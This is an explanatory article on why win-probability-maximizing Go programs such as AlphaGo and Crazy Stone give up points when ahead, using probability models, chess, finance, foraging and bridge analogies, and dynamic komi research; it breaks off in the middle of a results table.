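# Cautious play by game AIs that maximize the chance of winning rather than the margin

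## What do these programs aim at, and what do their slack moves look like?

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In 2016 and 2017, the program beat two of the strongest players in the world, Lee Sedol of South Korea and Ke Jie of China. DeepMind trained it to win games, regardless of the margin. Professional players who studied its games noticed that, oddly, once AlphaGo was ahead, it often gave up points it could have kept, and it sometimes won by the smallest margin the rules allow. Other Go programs with the same aim also do this, and reports of the behaviour date from years before AlphaGo.

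Go commentators call a move slack when it gives up points compared with the best available move but does not lose the game. Why a program would play such a move depends partly on what players count at the end of a game and how much of that count the program receives.

### How Go is scored

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones captures and removes them. Players try to capture stones and to fence off empty space. According to *AlphaGo* (2016), a post on Google's research blog, the game began in China more than 2,500 years ago and has over 40 million players.

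A game ends when both players pass because neither sees anything left to gain. Under the Chinese rules used in AlphaGo's matches, players then get one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty crossing those stones enclose. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. Komi was 7.5 in those matches, and the half point rules out a tie. Suppose Black ends with 184 of the board's 361 crossings and White with 177. Black leads by 7 on the board, but White wins by half a point after komi. With 185 against 176, Black would have led by 9 and won by 1.5.

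The margin is the number of points by which a player wins or loses. In ordinary competition, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Players who see that they cannot catch up usually resign, and the game then has no margin because nobody counts the points.

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that strong human players tend to estimate the value of a move in points. This makes slack moves stand out, and a commentator who sees a move worth two points less than another available move will usually call it an error.

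### From the final count to the choice of a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the first AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability, to imitate the moves of human experts. The network then trained through self-play against earlier versions of itself. Every move before the end of a game earned a reward of zero. The winner then got +1 and the loser −1, whether the margin was half a point or fifty. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely.

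The self-play games also supplied the material for a value network, which estimates the outcome of a game from a position. The team took 30 million positions, each from a different game, paired every position with the +1 or −1 that ended its game, and trained the network to make the squared error of its predictions as small as possible. The best prediction under that rule is the average outcome. If w is the chance of winning from a position, the average outcome is

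v = w × (+1) + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1.

The network's output is a win probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so 0.8 means a 90 percent chance of winning and 0 means an even game.

AlphaGo chooses moves with a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks at many continuations and averages their estimated results. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and works down a tree of possible moves. At every step it follows the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus is large for moves the policy network rates as likely and shrinks as the search revisits them. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there. The 2016 version did this in two ways. It computed v with the value network, and it played the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy and recorded who won. Weighting the two equally gave the strongest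 play. The program then adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. After many simulations, it plays the move it visited most often.

The program computes the score when a crude playout fills the board, and again at the end of each self-play game. It uses the score only to determine who won, and records plus one for a win or minus one for a loss. The value network's output, the averages in the tree, the visit counts and the move all come from these values, so no later step can recover how large a win was.

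In his Scientific American article *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch gives the example that AlphaGo would take a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2016), in posts written during the Lee Sedol match, objected to a very similar example from a Go forum. The program would make this choice, but its search compares only the chances of winning, 90 percent with 85 percent (0.8 with 0.7 on the network's scale). The example wrongly suggests that the program weighs the size of a win against its likelihood.

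Later versions simplified the method and kept the aim. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without human games and merged the two networks into one, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that AlphaZero's training makes as small as possible:

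l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the outcome of the game and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities from the search. The third keeps the network's weights θ small. None of the three terms includes the score. In the same paper, the DeepMind team states that AlphaGo Zero "estimates and optimises the probability of winning".

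At a press conference in May 2017, DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and not the size of the winning margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). He added that the program takes the path it rates as most certain, "with less risk". This goes a little beyond the training objective, which has no separate term for risk or points. Hassabis (2026) described the same aim in *From games to biology and beyond*, a retrospective for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, writing that AlphaGo looked for the move "most likely to lead it to win", without mentioning margin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise presents AlphaGo Zero's value as an estimate of the probability of winning, learned from outcomes of +1 and −1.

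Such a program still takes points into account. Its value network evaluates the whole board, and in an open position the player with more territory usually wins more often, so points raise the estimated chance of winning as long as they help decide the game. The size of the effect depends on the stage of the game. In an example from *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, a move that loses one point might shift the win probability by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 late in it, when that point can decide who wins. A player can also be ahead on average score but more likely to lose. For example, a player might lose by 1.5 points six times in ten, and capture a large group and win by 30 the other four times. The average result is a win by about 11 points, but a program with AlphaGo's objective rates the position as bad because the chance of winning is only 40 percent.

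Most Go programs that learned from self-play share this objective. KataGo is a well-known exception because its designer also gave it some reward for score, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains.

### Slack moves in actual games

The behaviour was familiar to programmers before neural networks came into strong Go programs. In November 2007 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, presented his program Crazy Stone to an audience in Japan. Crazy Stone had no value network. It judged a move by playing many semi-random games to the end and counting how many of them it won. One of his slides shows three candidate moves with 4, 3 and 9 wins out of ten, and the rule is to pick the best winning rate. To spend its effort well, the program gave more playouts to moves with a high value of

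W/N + c√(log t / N),

where W is the number of playouts won after the move, N the number played after it, t the total for all moves, and c a constant that sets how much the program explores. The formula counts wins and leaves out points, just as AlphaGo's search does.

Under the heading "Playing Style", Coulom showed a game against an opponent named Jimmy with the title "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". The first half of that title describes slack play by a program that is ahead, and the second half concerns games in which it is behind. Coulom wrote in his abstract that the games he had picked would demonstrate the style of Monte Carlo programs in general, so he evidently regarded the narrow wins as typical of the method. Crazy Stone was then at the level of a decent amateur and had neither AlphaGo's networks nor its strength, so the behaviour doesn't require either. The two programs share a search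 that averages wins and losses.

AlphaGo played thirteen games in its formal matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, but only two went to a count and so have a final margin. The first was its opening game against Fan, the European champion, in October 2015, which it won by 2.5 points. All five games against Lee ended by resignation, including the fourth, which Lee won. The fifth game came closest to a count. Lee resigned at move 280, by which point Fan, who wrote the commentary that DeepMind published, had begun to think that a game would finally be decided by counting. Irpan reported that observers put AlphaGo's lead on the board at 2.5 points.

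There were still moves in that match that gave up points. In the endgame of the second game, AlphaGo played a move that many commentators called a mistake, and it went on to win. A more dramatic case comes from the fifth game. In *Challenge Match*, Fan (2016) describes how AlphaGo, playing White, made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 after which a group of its stones died. By the human standard of looking for the best move, he thought the choice foolish. When he checked the program's data, the win probability had barely changed. It was 56 percent after move 26 and passed 70 percent by move 68, after White had gained a lot elsewhere on the board. At move 144 it reached 92 percent, although Fan described the gap in points as small. The exchange shows how much the program's estimate can differ from a count of the stones just lost. It is a poor example of a leader playing safe, though, because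 the game was still open and White got something in return for the stones.

The best-known narrow win came on 23 May 2017 in Wuzhen, China, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in the first game of their match. Ke played Black and lost by half a point after 289 moves, but people who followed the game did not think it was very close. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank and an English-language commentator on the game, thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on, according to Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf wrote that Ke never seemed to have a real chance. Ke resigned the other two games.

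Professionals at the event already expected this behaviour. The day after the game, David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, told a forum there that the new version could give the version that beat Lee a three-stone handicap, meaning three free moves at the start. He warned that the figure might not carry over to games against people. According to Andy Okun's report *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (2017), some professionals suggested that this was because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when ahead, so the weaker version, starting with a three-stone lead, may give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up. They pointed to the previous day's game, in which AlphaGo had let Ke get to within half a point.

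Redmond has publicly reviewed more of these games than almost anyone. In August 2017 he looked back on the sixty online games that AlphaGo Master, the version Ke faced in Wuzhen, had won against top professionals around the start of that year. He admired its skill at simplifying complicated positions, but also described "a disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame", which led to wins by the smallest possible margin. American Go E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017) quotes him and introduces his videos on fifty games that AlphaGo played against itself. Among other things, he wanted to find out whether AlphaGo still had this habit in the new games.

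Viewers of the series describe a recurring pattern. About twenty moves before the end, the winning side leads by 1.5 or 2.5 points. It then plays several moves that are slightly worse than the best ones, which shrink its lead but never lose the game, and it wins by half a point. In July 2020, Redmond announced the forty-fourth game as a wild fight with two large groups in danger, ending in "a half point difference of course", according to American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020). He found something similar in games between Master and AlphaGo Zero, some of which ended by half a point. In one, he had the feeling that Master was "closing up shop" because it rated its position as winning, though he also wondered whether it had misread a long sequence, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017).

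Researchers outside DeepMind drew the same conclusion from published games. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) proposes a program that can aim at a chosen margin. It says one drawback of AlphaGo and its relatives is that, when ahead, they choose inferior moves and often win by small margins. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) cites moves 210 and 214 of one game as endgame examples of such moves.

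Narrow wins are weak evidence of slack play on their own. Players who are far behind resign, so the games that reach a count are mostly close, whoever is playing, and final margins would tend to be small even if no one ever played a slack move. A half-point win can also come from an evenly matched game. Redmond's observation is better evidence because it concerns what happens within a game. The program is ahead and an expert can point to a move that would keep the lead, but the program plays another move and still wins.

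Programs sometimes give up points even when they are behind. In a game AlphaGo played against itself shortly before the Lee Sedol match, White's move 126 gave up territory for no visible gain. The program's own estimate had Black slightly ahead at the time, so protecting a lead cannot explain the move. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan allowed that the program may prefer clear positions but decided that "this move must be called a mistake". White still won the game by resignation.

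Observers in 2016 quickly saw a purpose in such moves. *Nature* wrote, in a passage that the mathematics magazine Chalkdust quotes, that the algorithm "seems to be holding back its power". An objective that ignores points permits slack moves, but it does not alone explain why a program that is ahead should play them when it could play moves that keep the points. It also leaves open whether a program that gives points away is really holding back or is maximizing its chance of winning regardless of the margin.

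## Why does a leader who maximizes the chance of winning accept a smaller lead?

A player who is ahead in Go often has to choose between extra points and a simpler position. Suppose White leads but has a large group that is not completely safe. White can protect the group, or take a few points elsewhere and trust that Black cannot kill it. Protecting the group leaves White with a smaller lead in most continuations, but it may raise White's chance of winning, because losing the group was the most likely way to lose the game.

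A program that maximizes its win probability will protect the group whenever doing so makes a win more likely, no matter how many points it gives up. How many points a leader can safely give up depends on how uncertain the result still is, and a simple model makes this relation exact.

### The lead and its spread

Until a game ends, its final margin is uncertain. Suppose the possible margins follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the player's expected lead in points and is negative for a player who is behind. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from that mean. The player wins if the margin ends above zero, and the chance of that is

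P(win) = Φ(m/s).

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is about 84 percent, and Φ(2) is about 98 percent. The chance of winning therefore depends only on the ratio of the lead to the spread.

| Situation | Move | m | s | m/s | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Keeps the most points | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 84.1% |
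| Ahead | Slack but safe | 6 | 5 | 1.20 | 88.5% |
| Behind | Keeps the most points | −6 | 10 | −0.60 | 27.4% |
| Behind | Wilder | −8 | 15 | −0.53 | 29.7% |

The leader in the table gives up 40 percent of the lead but halves the spread, so the ratio of lead to spread rises, and so does the chance of winning. By the same formula, the player who is behind has a better chance with the wilder move. It increases the expected deficit by a third, from 6 points to 8, but increases the spread by half, so more of the bell curve falls on the winning side of zero.

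Giving up points does not by itself improve the chance of winning. If the leader's slack move cut the expected lead to 6 but left the spread at 10, the chance of winning would fall from 84.1 to 72.6 percent. While the result is in doubt, a program with accurate estimates should give up points only when doing so also reduces the spread.

For small changes, calculus gives the price a leader can afford. The win probability stays level when

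change in m = (m/s) × change in s.

With a lead of 10 and a spread of 10, a player can give up as much as one point of lead for each point of spread removed without lowering the chance of winning. With a lead of 20 and the same spread, the limit is two points. In an even game m is zero, so a small reduction in spread isn't worth giving up any points. For a player who is behind, the ratio is negative, so the player should be willing to give up points for more spread.

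A leader who is far ahead can thus give up more points for safety and still be very likely to win, but gains less by doing so. At a lead of 40 and a spread of 10, the chance of winning exceeds 99.99 percent. Four more points or a little more safety would barely change it, and when every sensible move wins, the formula gives no reason to prefer one to another.

The model also explains how a lead can shrink while the program's estimated chance of winning barely changes. A lead of 20 points with a spread of 12, a lead of 10 with a spread of 6 and a lead of 2 with a spread of 1.2 all give a 95.2 percent chance of winning. Spread normally falls during a game because each move leaves fewer ways for the game to continue. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* describes games in which Black starts with a large handicap and steadily loses points, while Black's estimated chance of winning stays above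 90 percent and then collapses when the expected score turns negative. The same paper notes that a small, constant lead pushes the win probability towards an extreme as the game goes on. In the model, a 2-point lead gives a 58 percent chance of winning when the spread is 10 and a 98 percent chance when the spread is 1.

### Where the caution comes from

The player in this model is cautious because of the threshold payoff, not a built-in preference for safety. A threshold payoff depends only on whether the result passes a fixed line, which in Go is a margin of zero.

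If the spread is 10 points, raising the lead from 0 to 10 lifts the chance of winning from 50 to 84.1 percent, but the next 10 points lift it only to 97.7 percent. Suppose a player who leads by 10 can take a fair coin flip for 10 points, with the rest of the game as uncertain as before. The flip would leave the player either level, with a 50 percent chance of winning, or 20 ahead, with a 97.7 percent chance. The average is 73.9 percent, which is lower than 84.1 percent, so the player should decline, even though the flip loses no points on average.

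A player who trails by 10 has a 15.9 percent chance of winning. The same flip leads either to an even game, where the chance is 50 percent, or to a deficit of 20, where it is 2.3 percent. The average is 26.1 percent, so this player should accept the flip.

The same objective therefore makes the player cautious when it leads and willing to gamble when it trails. Economists who count results in wins would call this player risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result, not its spread. It looks risk-averse only if they count in points, and only while it leads. A player with a fixed dislike of risk would refuse the coin flip in both positions. The "less risk" that Hassabis spoke of in Wuzhen results from the objective and holds only when the program is ahead.

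### A chess match with two styles of play

The effect does not depend on the model's assumption of a bell curve. *Lecture Slides on Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2009) gives the example of a chess match with only a few possible results. Dynamic programming solves a series of decisions by starting with the last one and working backwards.

A player faces an opponent in a two-game match, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Before each game, the player chooses a style. Timid play draws with probability p_d and otherwise loses. Bold play wins with probability p_w, which is below one half, and otherwise loses. *Finite horizon model*, a chapter of lecture notes, adds the rule for ties. If the match is tied after two games, the next player to win a game wins the match. Timid play can't win a game, so the player always plays boldly in this phase and wins the match with probability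 p_w.

In the notes, p_d is 0.9 and p_w is 0.45. Timid play then earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points a game, and bold play earns 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so a player who cared only about average points would have no reason to prefer either. But the points from a single game vary much more with bold play, with a standard deviation of about 0.50, compared with 0.15 for timid play.

A player who is timid in both games can win the match only by drawing twice and then winning the tiebreak:

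0.9 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.3645, or about 36.5 percent.

A player who is bold in both games can win both, or win one and then the tiebreak:

0.45² + (2 × 0.45 × 0.55) × 0.45 = 0.2025 + 0.2228 = 0.4253, or about 42.5 percent.

A player who decides in advance to play one game boldly and the other timidly, in either order, also has a 42.5 percent chance of winning the match. No plan that ignores the score gives a better chance.

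The player can do better by waiting for the result of the first game. Atanasov, in *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm*, finds the best rule by working backwards from the second game. With the numbers above, the player's chances of winning the match at the start of the second game are as follows.

| Score before the second game | If timid | If bold |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead 1–0 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945 | 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.698 |
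| Level 0.5–0.5 | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 | 0.45 |
| Behind 0–1 | 0 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.203 |

The player should be timid when ahead and bold otherwise. In the first game, with the score level, bold play is also better, because it gives the player a chance of a lead to protect. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player*, a page on a mathematics website, adds up the possible results under this rule. The player wins the first game and draws the second with probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, which wins the match outright. A win followed by a loss has probability 0.045, and a loss followed by a win 0.2475. Those two sequences lead to a tiebreak, so the total is

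0.405 + 0.45 × (0.045 + 0.2475) = 0.5366, or about 53.7 percent.

A player who is weaker in every game has become the favourite to win the match. The average total from the two games is still 0.9 points under every plan, because the player averages 0.45 points per game in either style.

The gain comes from distributing the same average score differently across matches. A player who is always bold wins the match 2–0 in 20 percent of cases and reaches a tiebreak in almost 50 percent. A player who turns timid when ahead never wins 2–0, but wins 1.5–0.5 in 40.5 percent of cases and needs a tiebreak in 29 percent. Both players lose 0–2 in 30 percent of matches. The second player gives up large wins for a greater number of narrow ones. Coulom's slide "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot" described the same pattern in Crazy Stone.

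Chalkdust illustrates the same point with a coin-flipping game, which it uses to explain AlphaGo's strategy. On each of ten turns, the player chooses how many fair coins to toss, from zero to ten, and gains a point for each head and loses one for each tail. The opponent receives half a point per turn and finishes with 5. The player's expected score is zero under any strategy, so the player finishes 5 points behind on average.

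A player who tosses all 100 coins wins 31 percent of the time. The normal model gives about the same answer, Φ(−5/10) = 30.9 percent, because 100 coins have a standard deviation of 10. A player who tosses the best number of coins for the current score, gambling heavily when behind and stopping once the score reaches 6, wins 51 percent of the time. Those wins are usually narrow, and because the expected score is still zero, the losses must be heavy enough to balance them. If 51 percent of games end with 6 points or more, the other games must average below −6, so the player loses them by more than 11 points on average.

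In both examples the opponent is passive, which makes protecting a lead easier than it might be in practice. A reader on the Cut the Knot page remarks that being able to draw under all circumstances is a valuable skill, and that the strategy depends on the opponent's style. A player who is behind benefits from a wider spread of possible results, so the leader has to narrow that spread against opposition. A chess player who is behind in a match would probably avoid quiet positions, and a Go player who is behind can try to start a fight.

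### Investors, foraging animals and bridge players

The economist A. D. Roy proposed essentially the same formula for investors in 1952. Under his safety-first rule, an investor names a disastrous return and picks the portfolio with the smallest chance of falling below it. If a portfolio's returns are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the disaster level is d, the chance of avoiding disaster is

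Φ((μ − d)/σ).

This is the formula for Go with the threshold moved from zero to d. Which of two portfolios is safer can depend on d. An investor who wants to avoid any loss sets d at zero. A portfolio with an average return of 10 percent and a spread of 10 then avoids disaster 84.1 percent of the time, and one with an average of 6 and a spread of 5 does so 88.5 percent of the time. The two portfolios correspond to the leader's two moves. If the investor needs at least 3 percent, the ranking reverses. The portfolio with the higher average then avoids disaster 75.8 percent of the time, and the steadier one 72.6 percent.

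Browne points out in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* that minimizing the chance of a shortfall is the same as maximizing the chance of reaching a goal, and that such strategies can carry substantial investment risk. The name "safety first" for this rule can therefore mislead. An investor whose goal is far above the average return will favour risky investments, for the same reason that a trailing Go player prefers riskier moves.

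Browne also explains that Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can fall far from its mean, so he did not need to assume a bell curve. Applied to Go, the inequality means that the chance of losing from a lead of m is at most s²/m². That limit falls as m/s rises, so it ranks the leader's two moves in the same order as the normal model. But the limit is very loose. It allows a 69 percent chance of losing for the slack move, where the normal model gives 11.5 percent, and it rules out nothing for the other move.

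Biologists reached a similar formula for animals that must eat a certain amount to survive, such as a small bird before a cold night. If the bird needs R units of food, and a feeding place offers μ on average with a standard deviation of σ, its chance of surviving is Φ((μ − R)/σ). The bird should choose the steadier place if it expects more food than it needs, and the more variable place if it expects less, since an average meal would then leave it to starve.

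De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021), in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, trace this idea to experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues with yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird. One feeder always offered the same number of seeds, while the other varied around the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the constant feeder, and birds short of energy preferred the variable one. Biologists call this the energy budget rule. A more recent version adds that the preference should fade when the budget is very high or very low, because the choice of feeder then hardly affects survival. In the normal model, the preference also fades when a Go player is far ahead or hopelessly behind.

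Later animal studies give the rule only mixed support. Bees have ignored risk in some experiments, avoided it in others and followed the rule in a few. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time at variable food sources than at steady ones when the next source was near. When the next source was far away, which made food harder to get, they spent equal time at both. The rule predicts a shift in this direction, but the rats did not come to prefer the variable sources.

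A safe choice on its own is poor evidence of a threshold, as experiments by De Agrò and colleagues show. They trained ants on two sources of sugar water with the same average strength, one constant and one variable, and 58 of 64 ants chose the constant one. When the variable source was richer on average, 48 of 64 still chose the constant one. The researchers suspected that ants perceive sweetness in proportions, so that very weak sugar water counts against a source more than very strong sugar water counts for it. When they chose strengths that would balance if ants perceived sweetness this way, the ants showed no clear preference. These ants seem to have avoided risk because of how they perceive food, not because they had a threshold to meet. Better evidence of a threshold would be a preference that reverses when the expected result falls below it.

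Card players are a clearer case because they know the payoff and choose their play to suit it. In contract bridge, one pair commits to winning at least a certain number of the thirteen tricks in a deal. This number is the contract, and the player who tries to make it is the declarer. Under most scoring methods, extra tricks score little compared with making the contract. Declarers therefore use safety plays, which give up the chance of an extra trick to protect the contract against an unlucky distribution of the opponents' cards.

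In one textbook deal, the declarer needs twelve tricks and has the ace, queen and jack of diamonds, and the opponents hold the king. Immediately leading a low diamond towards the jack wins all thirteen tricks about 14 percent of the time, when the king is well placed, but the contract fails if the defender on the declarer's right holds the king and three other diamonds. Playing the ace first and then leading a low diamond towards the queen makes twelve tricks however the missing diamonds lie. The thirteenth trick would add 30 points to a contract worth at least 990, so this safer play is clearly right.

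The same players mostly avoid safety plays in tournaments that use matchpoint scoring, because each pair earns credit for every other pair it outscores on the same cards, and one extra trick can put it ahead of many of them. Late in such a tournament, a pair that needs exceptional results to win may even choose plays slightly against the odds, hoping for an unusual distribution of the cards, which bridge players call shooting. The players' caution depends on the scoring and their standing, as we would expect if a threshold causes it.

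### Where the normal model fails

Large groups in Go live or die as a whole, so the possible margins often form separate clusters rather than a bell curve. Suppose the leader with the unsafe group from the start of this section wins by 12 points nine times in ten if it leaves the group alone, and loses by 28 otherwise. The mean is 8 points and the standard deviation is 12, so the normal model gives a 75 percent chance of winning, but the real chance is 90 percent. If protecting the group guarantees a win by 4, a program that maximizes its win probability will still protect it, but this raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points rather than the 25 implied by the normal model.

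The error can also make the wrong player the favorite. The player in the earlier example is ahead on average score but loses narrowly six times in ten and wins by 30 points otherwise. With a standard deviation of about 15 points, the normal model would give this player a 76 percent chance of winning instead of the real 40 percent. Reducing the spread would not necessarily help the player. If the big wins shrank from 30 points to 5, the spread would fall sharply, but the player would win exactly as often as before. Spread harms a leader only when it turns some results into losses.

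For investors, too, a mean and a standard deviation are not always enough to identify the safer choice. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) studied Roy's rule for returns with skew, meaning that one tail of the distribution is longer than the other. Pav found that whether a cautious investor prefers positive skew, with its occasional very large gains, depends on the length of the investment, the expected return and the level that counts as a disaster.

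Go has no dice or hidden cards, so the spread comes from the players' mistakes and the limits of the program's analysis. Between perfect players, every position would have a definite result and the spread would be zero. For Crazy Stone, the spread was the variation among its semi-random playouts, and for AlphaGo's value network it was the variation among self-play games with similar positions. The program rates a move as safe if the leader rarely loses such games after it, and a stronger player might see no danger in a move the program rates as riskier.

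These programs estimate the chance of winning directly and don't need to calculate m or s, so an error in the normal model would affect this explanation but not their play. The model establishes that a leader can have a good reason to give up points. Showing that a particular slack move had such a reason would require evidence that it gave the program a better chance of winning than the move that kept the points.

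## When is a slack move caution, and when is it indifference?

A slack move is caution when it gives up points but raises the chance of winning by removing a risk. It is indifference when every sensible move already wins with near certainty, so the program's estimates differ only by noise and its choice is nearly arbitrary. The two look the same on the board, because in both cases the leader gives up points and still wins.

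They are not equally harmless. Caution protects a lead, while an indifferent program can drift towards danger with hardly any change in its estimates.

### Where the win curve is flat

The papers on SAI, the program that can aim at a chosen margin, explain indifference with a single formula. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, write a player's chance of winning on the board with x bonus points as

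σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. α is the player's expected lead on the board, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. If L is the expected lead after komi, the chance of winning the actual game is 1 / (1 + exp(−βL)). SAI's network outputs α and β instead of a single win probability.

β is high when the result is nearly settled, so it works like the inverse of the spread in the normal model. On a full-sized board, the paper puts its useful range between about 0.01 at the start of a game and about 10 at the end. The table below uses a β of 0.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

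| Lead | Chance of winning | Cost of giving up one point | Playouts needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 12.2 percentage points | 32 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.43 percentage points | 950 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 0.003 percentage points | 140,000 |

For a program like Crazy Stone, which estimates its chances from random playouts, the last column gives the number of playouts each of two moves needs before the real difference between them is as large as the typical sampling error. With 1,000 playouts per move, such a program would almost always detect the loss of a point when it leads by 1, but would do little better than guess when it leads by 20. A value network has no such sampling error, but its estimates contain other errors that can easily hide a difference of 0.003 percentage points.

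The slope of the curve is βp(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. For a given β, the slope is greatest in an even game and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A second paper, *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), which extends the program to the 9 by 9 board, compares this shrinking slope to the "vanishing gradient" problem in neural networks. Where a sigmoid is almost flat, changing its input hardly changes its output, so training gets almost no signal about which way to adjust the network. A Go program on the flat part of the curve likewise gets almost no signal about which moves keep points. SAI's score-seeking agents get around this by judging moves as if the game were closer than it is.

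Late in a game, the curve becomes almost a step. With β at 10, a lead of 2.5 points wins with near certainty, and a lead of half a point still wins 99.3 percent of the time. A program ahead by 2.5 points can therefore give up two of them with very little drop in its win probability, but giving up any more would lose the game. This fits Redmond's observation that AlphaGo's lead often shrank to half a point and no further.

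*Derived metrics for the game of Go* describes an online game in which this change seems to happen partway through. White was probably consulting a Go program, although there was no hard evidence. White's moves were almost perfect until move 86, when the estimated win rate reached 98 percent, and then became less exact while the win rate stayed level. The paper calls this a "safe play mode", which suggests caution, but at 98 percent there is little risk left to remove. The paper itself attributes slack moves to indifference, stating that a network has no preference for efficient moves once the win is secure.

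### Dynamic komi

Programmers ran into this problem before they had value networks. In his master's thesis, *MCTS with Information Sharing*, Baudiš (2011) presented Pachi, one of the strongest Go programs of the time, and attributed such programs' poor moves in lopsided positions to a low signal-to-noise ratio. When a game is almost won, a move that extends the lead wins only slightly more playouts than a move that does nothing, because random playouts win so often anyway.

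Baudiš wrote that strong human players with a large lead defend their remaining weak points and avoid complicated sequences. A program like Pachi may instead play with little caution and, in his words, "carelessly engage in sequences with high danger of mistakes".

His main test case was the handicap game, in which the weaker player takes Black and places up to nine stones before White moves. A program that receives a large handicap therefore starts on the flat part of the curve.

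Baudiš's remedy, dynamic komi, changes the komi only inside the program's search. A program that is far ahead might count a playout as a win only if the program wins it by more than 15 points. This moves the threshold to the steep part of the curve, where losing a point again lowers the win rate. A program that is far behind receives imaginary points instead. Go players had long suggested the idea, but programmers distrusted it because it makes the search less accurate about the real game. Althöfer (2012), in a reply to a journal article by Baudiš, also discussed versions in which a person adjusts the komi.

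Baudiš tried three ways of setting the imaginary komi:

- The linear method charges Black about 7 points for each handicap stone and reduces the charge steadily to zero by about move 200.
- The score-based method adjusts the komi according to the average score of recent playouts.
- The value-based method moves the komi one point at a time to keep the estimated win rate within a chosen band.

The value-based method worked best with a band of 45 to 50 percent, which made Pachi's search treat the game as even or slightly unfavourable. In even games against a copy of Pachi without dynamic komi, this version won 54.2 percent of games with 3.6 minutes of thinking time per game. It won 59.4 percent with 20 minutes and 58.3 percent with 30, with margins of error of about 3 points. The score-based version won 46 percent. Against GNU Go, an older program of a different type, the value-based method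 raised Pachi's win rate from 27.3 to 29.0 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

If Pachi's slack moves had mostly been caution, it should have lost more games when made to chase extra points. The value-based version won more, so at least some of those moves were probably poor choices. The self-play results don't settle this, because the method also changes how Pachi plays when behind. The handicap games are better evidence. When Pachi took Black and so started ahead, both the linear and the value-based method clearly improved its results against GNU Go. A weaker setting of GNU Go made even better use of the same handicaps, although Baudiš cautioned that the comparison may be distorted because GNU Go was playing another version of itself.

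AlphaGo could not use dynamic komi because its value network had learned to judge positions only at a komi of 7.5. In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained a network with 41 outputs, each giving Black's chance of winning at a different komi from −12.5 to 27.5. A finished game supplies a label for every output. If Black ends 3 points ahead on the board, the game counts as a win for Black at every komi below 3 and a loss at every komi above 3.

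For one position from such a game, the network gave Black a 68 percent chance at a komi of 0.5, 51 percent at 3.5 and 34 percent at 7.5. AlphaGo's network would output only the figure for 7.5. Having all the figures also makes it possible to estimate the score, because the komi at which Black's chance crosses 50 percent is roughly Black's expected lead on the board. Near the end of real games, this estimate was within 3 points of the final result about 75 percent of the time.

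The extra outputs also improved the ordinary win estimate, reducing its average squared error from 0.354 to 0.346. A program using the new network won 60.4 percent of 500 games against the same program with a standard value network. The figure rose to 67.6 percent when the network also learned to predict who would own each intersection at the end of the game. All these games used the usual komi of 7.5, so training on margins can help a program even when only the win counts.

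Wu and colleagues then added a dynamic komi method that takes its adjustment directly from the 41 outputs. They tested it in 250 games per condition against an older version of their program.

| Handicap given | Wins without dynamic komi | Wins with dynamic komi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 83.2% |
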